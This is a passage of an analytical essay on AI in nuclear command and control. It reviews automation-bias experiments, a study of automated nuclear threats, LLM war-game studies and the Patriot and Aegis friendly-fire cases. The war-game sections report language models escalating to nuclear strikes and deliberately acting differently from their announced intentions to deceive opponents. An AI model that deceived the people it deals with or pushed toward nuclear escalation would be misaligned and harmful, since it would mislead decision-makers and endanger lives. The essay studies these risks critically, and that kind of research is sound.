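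The spread is partly because some of the most important events have never happened. For an event that has not occurred in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues use a standard Bayesian formula that starts by treating every probability as equally likely. Its average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), which gives 1 in 6 after four opportunities and 1 in 2 after none. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but the result comes largely from the starting assumption. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values.

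The case for faster launch depends on how the risk of a surprise attack compares with the risk of launching by mistake, and nobody has made that comparison convincingly. According to an article in War on the Rocks on American nuclear policy, a surprise attack is probably not a significant risk, given the size and variety of American forces. Lowther and McGiffin believe that the danger of such an attack is growing. Neither side can cite a measured rate for either risk, because no country that could retaliate has suffered a surprise nuclear attack and no country has launched in response to a false alarm.

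The same difficulty affects the automatic mode. Suppose a president switched it on for a 30-day crisis, with two sensors of the quality described above. If the sensors' errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 1 in 7 million, and even a tiny improvement in deterrence would justify the risk. If 1 in 100 of their false alarms had a common cause, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000. The system would then reduce the overall risk of nuclear war only if it lowered the chance of a deliberate attack that month by more than that. To judge whether it would, its designers would have to know how often the sensors fail together and what enemy leaders would have done without the system.

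## Experiments with people who use or face automated systems

Officials who promise to keep a human in the loop assume that this person will notice at least some of the machine's mistakes. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s, mostly in aviation and medicine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance on a machine's output, known as automation bias, can leave a human in the loop with little meaningful control over an AI system.

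A person who follows a machine's wrong advice makes an error of commission, as a warning officer would by reporting sunlight on clouds as a missile because the software did. A person who overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert makes an error of omission, as the officer would by missing a real launch that the software filtered out. The historical false alarms could reveal only errors of commission, but experiments can test for both.

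### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each "flew" eight sessions of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

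The experimenters programmed the aid to fail on 12 of the 100 events, giving no alert for six and a wrong instruction for the other six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who checked the instruments could have responded correctly every time.

Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed an average of 65% of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so telling operators that their software is fallible may do little good. Errors were more common among students who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the gauges and the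 map.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the lapses "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the aid raised the overall score, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. It added roughly 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost roughly 6 on the 12 it got wrong. If a mistake on those 12 events had been twice as harmful as a mistake on a routine one, the students would have done better without the aid. In nuclear warning the difference in harm could be enormous, so software could raise average accuracy and still make a disaster more likely.

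Students who had the aid found the experiment just as difficult as those who did not, and they were no better at following the target with the joystick. The aid was a simple laboratory program, so the result is weak evidence about modern software, but it is a reason to measure workload savings instead of assuming them.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested automation bias on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples represented the adult population of each country except Russia and China, where they surveyed only city dwellers.

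Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random. These combinations, plus a control condition without advice, made nine conditions.

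Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the likelihood of switching depended on participants' "AI background", Horowitz and Kahn's term for a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate both it and their own understanding, and people who know more have learned its limits.

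If they are right, a short course on AI could make an officer more likely to rely on it too much. The experiment does not establish this, because it compared different people and did not train anyone. The upper end of the curve also depends on few participants, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, since a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. It is reasonable for someone that unsure to take advice from a supposedly well-tested system. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, against more than 25% for those who got none right. An expert in missile warning should presumably be harder to sway than most of these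 participants, at least on familiar cases.

### Cadets at West Point

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the summary statistics, cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds and the earlier respondents in 23%. Another comparison in the paper gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%. On either measure, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the earlier respondents.

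The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%), while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's possible benefits, but less likely to believe that it was more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason, though they acknowledge that their data cannot prove it.

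A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the cadets had less need of advice, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become widespread. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but knowledge of AI could well affect how people treat its advice.

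Even if the cadets' trust was well calibrated, it depended on a label describing how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. Such a label can be honest and informative for software that identifies aircraft, because testers can check the software against thousands of known examples. For software that recognises a nuclear attack, the label would have to rest on simulations, and it might mislead officers who had learned to trust well-tested systems.

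### Which remedies work

Skitka tested several remedies in a second cockpit experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, which said they could check the aid against the instruments. Others were told they must check it. A third group learned about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

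Only the training about automation bias made a clear difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students given the usual instructions. They still missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. This makes sense because a suspicious person can check a wrong instruction, but a missing alert gives no sign that anything needs checking. For nuclear warning, the result suggests that training might help officers reject a false alarm but would help them less in finding a launch that the software had discarded.

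In the experiment, pairs made as many errors as individuals. This matters because nuclear forces often require two people to agree. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment did not test a colleague whose only job was to check the aid. A missile crew's two-person rule also has a different purpose, to prevent one person from acting alone. Still, a second officer who looks at the same screen may not provide an independent check.

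Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots did no better when the experimenters made them accountable for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experimenters had made them so, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also "remembered" signals that confirmed the computer's report, although those signals had never appeared. An officer who made the same mistake could sincerely tell a missile conference that a second sensor had confirmed an attack when none had.

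A more promising remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this reduces over-reliance. It also leaves a record of where the software changed someone's mind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with medical specialists examining tissue samples, used such records to measure automation bias. The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if the specialist's first estimate was right, the AI was wrong and the final answer was wrong.

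Horowitz and Kahn's participants also had to answer before they received advice, so the experiment may understate how far people would follow an AI whose conclusion they saw first. Officers would be in that position if the merged picture was the first thing on their screens.

A warning centre could adopt this remedy by having one officer assess the satellite and radar data before seeing the software's assessment. But this would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save. If the software saved five minutes and the officer's assessment took two, the net saving would be three minutes. If there were as much data as officials expect, the officer could not assess it without the software.

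Explanations from the software are less reliable as a safeguard. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. An alert that displayed a radar track beside the satellite image might make checking that easy. A fluent written argument that an attack was likely probably would not, because the officer would still have to examine the underlying data.

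*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists other proposals, including showing how uncertain the software's answer is and giving arguments for a different one. These are sensible, but an uncertainty figure helps only if it is accurate, which would be hard to establish for nuclear warnings.

### Would warning crews do better?

Some evidence suggests that experiments exaggerate automation bias. Of thirteen studies of AI systems that explain their advice, nine found the bias and four did not, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the others used online workers, who had no stake in the result and an interest in finishing quickly. When experts did show bias on their normal tasks, it was much weaker. Thirteen studies is a small number, but the pattern is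 a good reason not to apply the students' 65% figure to nuclear officers.

Other differences suggest that nuclear crews might do worse. The cockpit aid failed on about one event in eight and the advice about aircraft was wrong at random, so participants had regular chances to learn that they should check. A warning officer could work for years without seeing the software make a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more of these errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Confirmation bias* cites the same reviewers' finding that a heavy mental workload worsens automation bias, and a warning officer's workload would be heaviest during an apparent attack.

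More accurate software can be safer even if people check it less. Suppose a program makes 12 errors in 100 cases and its users catch half, leaving six. If a better program makes only one error and the users miss it, one is left. But managers may still count on the users to catch such errors when they no longer do.

People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training officers to distrust software would have made that mistake more likely. Warning officers need to know when the software is likely to be wrong, rather than trust or distrust it in general.

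The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. None of the experiments described here reproduced those conditions for a nuclear warning. The participants were students, members of the public and civilian pilots, and the cadets received only 0.1% of the points in a course for taking part. The experiments make it unsafe to assume that a human in the loop will catch a machine's mistakes, but planners cannot use them to estimate how many a trained warning crew would miss. For that, researchers would need to give serving officers realistic exercises in which the software sometimes falsely reported a missile or wrongly discarded one, without the officers knowing when.

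### Facing an automated threat

People also have to respond to an opponent's machines. Schwartz and Horowitz used their Estonian scenario to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They published the study as *Delegating Destruction* (2026), and their preprint, *Out of the Loop* (2025), describes the experiments in full. They registered their predictions before collecting data, which makes it harder to pass off a chance result as one they had predicted.

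All the participants were British, and all read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin then warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, and said Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack. He did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it.

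Participants then read a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In the non-automated condition, he would give the order himself. In the automated condition, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both groups learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated group also learned that the system was switched on.

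Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. The first version included a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed it from the later versions because it might have exaggerated the difference between the conditions. Each member of the public read only one of the two explicit threats, while the MPs read both in random order.

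An explicit threat worked better than a vague one in all three samples. In the first, making the threat explicit raised the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35% to 56%, and lowered support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia from 54% to 45%. The table shows the additional effect of automation when the threat was explicit.

| Sample | Russian nuclear use seemed likelier | People were readier to back down | An accidental launch seemed likelier |
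|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (0.56 points) | Yes, by about 9 points | No significant difference |

Schwartz and Horowitz describe their evidence for the effect of automation as "somewhat inconsistent". They tested the theory that automation makes a threat more believable, and that people who believe a threat are more willing to back down. Both effects appeared only in the first sample, which had read the strongest wording. Even in that sample, belief in the threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down.

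The MPs were more willing to give way to an automated threat, even though they thought nuclear use was about equally likely in both cases, roughly 39%. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in control, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that an unprecedented automatic system would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but Schwartz and Horowitz suggested them after seeing the results.

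The difference of nine percentage points also amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs. On the original seven-point scale, automation moved the average answer by 0.18 points. Schwartz and Horowitz were less cautious in their August 2026 War on the Rocks article, where they wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This describes the first public sample well, but not the MPs.

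### An incentive that has nothing to do with efficiency

The efficiency argument for automation depends on what a machine can do for its owner, but in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario the benefit comes from what an opponent believes. A launch system could be slower, more expensive and less accurate than human officers and still help Russia keep NATO out of Estonia, as long as NATO's leaders thought nobody would stop it from launching. The scenario applies Schelling's logic of commitment to an invasion.

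The usual replies to the efficiency argument would not remove this incentive. A government that wanted to frighten an opponent would not care if an audit showed that automation saved no time, and keeping a human in the loop would defeat its purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that even fear of accidents could help the country making the threat, since it gives the other side another reason to back down.

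Explicit nuclear threats also had drawbacks for Russia in the experiments. They made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. In the first sample, automation did not make these reactions significantly stronger. A government that had already decided to make an explicit threat might therefore think that automating it would not further harm its image abroad. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the government would gain its advantage at once, while the opponent's extra military spending would take years to have an effect.

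But a government could get most of the benefit without automation. Among the MPs, replacing the vague threat with an explicit one under Putin's control produced about 70% of the increase in willingness to back down that the automated threat produced. The extra benefit from automation would have to be worth the risk that a false alarm might start a nuclear war. The experiments measured only how the targets of a threat would react, not whether any leader would accept that risk, or give up control over his own weapons, for a modest bargaining advantage.

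The scenario also favoured the automated system, because participants were told that it existed and was switched on. A real government would have doubts about both, and Russia would find it hard to dispel them without revealing how the system worked.

The use of MPs is a strength, since few experiments on nuclear threats include working politicians. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review in which politicians and other elites nearly always responded in the same direction as the public, but also studies that found larger gaps on nuclear questions. The MPs' answers fit the second finding, because the MPs were less inclined than the public to think Putin would carry out his threat. However, most MPs would not make the decision in such a crisis. They answered a short survey without secret intelligence, advice from generals or pressure from allies, and no lives depended on their answers.

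## Simulated nuclear crises played by language models

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to an automated opponent. Other researchers have had language models play the national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a widely reported tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported that the paper was a preprint and had not been peer reviewed.

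### The tournament

Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta had 347 warheads but far more soldiers. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and fear of a first strike.

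On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options based on the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". Eight options were concessions and one was a return to pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and the last ten were nuclear. Payne gave each option a score from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. Announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" scored 125, a tactical strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000.

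The country that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A lead of five points won the game outright. To simulate accidents, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a model's chosen nuclear option with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended.

The table gives each model's wins against its rivals and how often its actions reached each of three levels. The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting a game against a copy of itself as two.

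| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they did choose, returning to pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

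### What the 95% figure counts

Payne gives 95% in one passage as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and in another as the share with tactical nuclear use. Press reports mostly repeated the second claim. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons "were used" in 95% of the games, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* described at least one detonation in 20 of 21.

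The number of games with a detonation may be slightly lower than the number counted as tactical use. Payne counted every action that scored 450 or higher as tactical use, but two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities or preparations for a strike. He also writes that three times in the tournament, a country made such a threat when no one had used a nuclear weapon.

Three games reached full strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen lower options, scored 725 and 950, and the accident rule raised them to 1,000. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only escalate a crisis. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, and the two that led to strategic war ended the game before GPT-5.2 could respond. The objection is a fair criticism of any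 claim that GPT-5.2 was willing to destroy cities, but it does not explain why all three models chose nuclear options so often.

The critique also notes that even the most aggressive model took actions scoring 450 or higher in no more than 11% of its decisions. This is compatible with the 95% figure because a game averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 10% chance of scoring that high, about 96% of games would include at least one such decision. The rate per game is more relevant to a long crisis, in which one nuclear strike may be enough to cause a catastrophe, while the rate per decision is more relevant to someone who asks a model for advice once.

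### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. The median of its highest scores was 175 without a deadline, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one. It reached 450 in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. In the race for minerals, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and chose a tactical nuclear strike, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it won the game.

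Payne concludes that training had given GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint that time pressure could overcome. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. This is a serious problem because some of the deadline scenarios practically told the models to use nuclear weapons. In the first-strike scenario, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in one about regime survival, they read that "all options must be considered".

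The race for minerals is better evidence that deadlines have an effect, because its prompt did not mention nuclear weapons. Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, but his list of the 21 games includes no such match. Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would settle the question.

How a model behaves under time pressure matters for nuclear command because leaders have limited time to respond to a real warning. A tester who tried a model only in slow crises might conclude that it was cautious, and officers might then use it when a president had ten minutes to decide.

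### Deception and reading the opponent

The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but in moves scored between 200 and 500 it went further than announced 70% of the time. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time and wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Payne told Axios he was surprised by how easily the models had grasped the potential of deception.

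Payne describes the deception as spontaneous, but the game made it easy. The models had to choose an announcement and an action separately, and judge whether the opponent's actions matched its announcements. The briefing for Beta's leader also described him as "unpredictable" and "cunning", so a model in that role was partly acting as described. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever country it played.

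One of Payne's main examples of deception is doubtful. In the regime survival game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, sometimes after announcing more aggressive action. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into strategic war. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation. But its announcement on that turn matched the campaign it chose, although Gemini could not see the announcement in time. The record is better evidence that Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2 than that GPT-5.2 had planned to mislead it.

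Gemini's mistake is relevant to proposals such as Peters's, in which a model predicts how an enemy would react to a strike. Before the attack, Gemini had identified the gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions but wrongly predicted an all-out conventional mobilisation. Claude made a similar error in another game, treating GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness just before GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

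The models' predictions fell within 50 points of the opponent's move 51% to 66% of the time. At the lower end of the scale, that margin is wide enough to cover the gap between limited sanctions (20) and artillery exchanges with air strikes (60). In 6% to 11% of predictions, the models underestimated the opponent's move by 200 points or more. The opponents were other language models, so these figures do not show how well the models would predict a foreign government.

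### Older studies and newer models

Payne was following two earlier studies. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had models run several invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or simply asked for the team's actions. The models also failed to reproduce the effect of the players' backgrounds.

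Newer models vary in how often they threaten or use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 76 crisis scenarios, each with five possible responses. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them much more often. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

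The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

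*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found much higher rates with a different design. Nine models advised a country that had nuclear weapons against one that had none. In the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win, retaliation was impossible, and civilians were not mentioned. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition, even when its side was already winning. In English-language runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched unless its side was losing badly.

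Small changes to the prompt had large effects on some models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs. This rose to 93% when the prompt also told it to write all its analysis in English, and was 37% when the prompt asked for the analysis in Japanese instead. Touchent ran each condition only 30 times, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers in one and launched almost every time in another, so no single figure describes how likely it is to recommend nuclear weapons. Even at a constant 2% per decision, a game with 31 independent decisions would include at least one nuclear strike nearly half the time. These studies also can't show whether models have become more or less aggressive since 2024, because none of them ran the old and new models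 through the same game.

### The rules or the model

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the rules of the games cause much of the escalation. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and let them set their own aims and describe any move they liked. The models avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

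League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version, and they accept that the results are not conclusive. They contrast their explanation with one by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who attribute escalation to training text that contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

Payne's rules support League and Dawson's suspicion. A country that made a concession while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and a large enough loss ended the game. The rules reduced each side's forces after combat but did not count dead civilians when deciding who had won. No model made a concession, which is less surprising under these rules than Payne suggests.

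The rules alone cannot explain the escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, while Claude and Gemini quickly escalated under the same rules. Jensen and colleagues also found large differences between models' answers to identical questions. The games seem to reward escalation, and some models respond to that reward more readily than others.

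League and Dawson propose a direct test in which one fixed version of a model plays one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether it is given a set goal and whether it chooses from a menu of options. This could separate the effects of these two conditions, which differ between their games and Payne's. More runs alone would not help, because a bias in the model or the rules would appear in every run.

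People might also escalate in such games. League and Dawson note that war games give human players a strong bias toward action that is absent in reality. Payne calls the models' nuclear use "remarkably high" by historical standards, but leaders in real crises face consequences that players don't. It would be fairer to compare the models with officers or officials playing the same game, which neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did.

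### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so his tournament does not show what would happen if a country adopted one. The more realistic danger is biased or unstable advice. Pranay Vaddi suggested to ChinaTalk that AI could recommend options to a president during a nuclear war, for example by identifying targets that had already been destroyed.

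Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that two officers seeking advice from a language model could ask the same question and receive different answers, one of which included a nuclear threat. If only one officer asked, nobody would know that the other answer was possible. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement, but staff would then have to decide which answer to pass on.

The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. Averaged across the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. An American analyst who used these models to simulate both countries in the same situation would see North Korea as much more dangerous. This difference may be partly accurate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias, since they had no correct answers to compare the models'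 answers with.

Unlike the models in these studies, a military system could have secret intelligence, special training and instructions to list peaceful options first, and officers would question its answers. These differences might make its advice safer, but the sensitivity to prompts that Touchent found is a reason to test the finished system rather than assume so. League and Dawson found another weakness to test for. In their games about the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats familiar history could be a poor guide to a nuclear crisis, which would probably have no close precedent.

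### Measuring the effect of advice on people

None of these studies measured whether a model's advice changes what people decide. Jensen and colleagues call for research on people and models working together, and the instability they found would make this easier to test. Researchers could take a scenario in which one model recommended a nuclear threat in some runs and restraint in others. Serving officers would record their own choice, see one of the model's two answers at random, and then make a final choice. Since the model and the scenario would be the same, any systematic difference between officers shown the threat and those shown restraint would come from the advice.

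Such an experiment could be fairly small. If 10% of officers would choose a nuclear threat on their own, and 14% of those who disagreed with the advice would adopt it, about 23% would choose the threat after advice to make it, compared with 9% after advice to show restraint. With about 100 officers in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The 14% is only a rough guide, because it comes from the West Point aircraft experiment, where cadets changed their answers in that share of rounds.

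Comparing two whole models would be much harder. If one recommended nuclear options 23% of the time and the other 8%, the difference would, under the same assumptions, change only about 2% of the officers' final choices. Detecting that reliably would take more than 3,000 officers in each group, although an effect of this size could still matter in a real crisis.

A third group should receive advice from a human staff officer, because people also give biased advice. Some officers should have only a few minutes to decide, since Payne's results suggest that deadlines may change the model's advice, and deadlines could also change how much people check it. The researchers could measure how much the advice changed people's decisions but not whether it improved them, because experts would disagree about the right choice.

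## Automated and AI-assisted weapons in conventional wars

Conventional war offers the nearest evidence of how nuclear officers might supervise fast machines when lives depend on it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, lists weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades, including the US Army's Patriot air defence system, the Aegis combat system on American warships, and the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range. More recently, Israel and the United States have used AI to help draw up lists of targets.

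### Two systems with nearly the same controls

Patriot and Aegis use radar to find and track aircraft and missiles, then guide interceptors towards them. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems' operating modes, which divide the work between crew and computer in much the same way.

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each radar track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
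| Software labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine |
| Software picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

In the first three modes a human is in the loop, and in the last a human is on the loop. The labels depend on a track's position and speed, its electronic emissions, and its reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Aegis can also delete tracks from the display if they look like clutter, for example from bad weather. Hiding probable false tracks from operators is therefore an old practice, which missile-warning software might also use.

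### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot air defence system came out of the 1991 Gulf War with a good reputation. When American forces took it to Iraq in 2003, it misidentified two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, as incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. In a third incident, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. But Kahn and colleagues report that in at least some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator approved firing at a wrongly labelled track.

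According to the same guidance, crews would have "very limited" time once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. A missile 90 kilometres away travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second, for example, would arrive in one minute. An operator could check the IFF reply in that time, and perhaps call another unit, but could hardly work out why the software had classified the target as a missile. Coalition aircraft over Iraq also far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even a low rate of misclassification could mean that a large share of reported threats were false, as with nuclear warnings.

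In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", and criticised the system's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy as badly suited to the mission. Other critics blamed training, which consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in effect a fully automatic one.

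### The Vincennes, 1988

The American cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in the Persian Gulf. The ship, one of the first with Aegis, was fighting Iranian vessels when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. Intelligence had suggested that Iran might attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the *Stark*, a year earlier.

The ship shot down the airliner, killing nearly 300 people, even though Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system also showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending, as an attacker might.

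This supports part of the case for automation. Fear and the expectation of an attack that weekend could not affect the computer's reading of the altitude. A program that blocked firing at any track it had labelled civilian, unless an officer overrode it, might have saved the airliner. Using automation to prevent a launch is much safer than using it to recommend one. NORAD's automatic message checks after 1980 did something similar for nuclear warning.

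The case for letting Aegis make the whole decision is weaker. Its computer was right about Flight 655, but Patriot's was wrong about the Tornado, and neither crew could know in advance whether its computer would be right.

### How much training and doctrine explain

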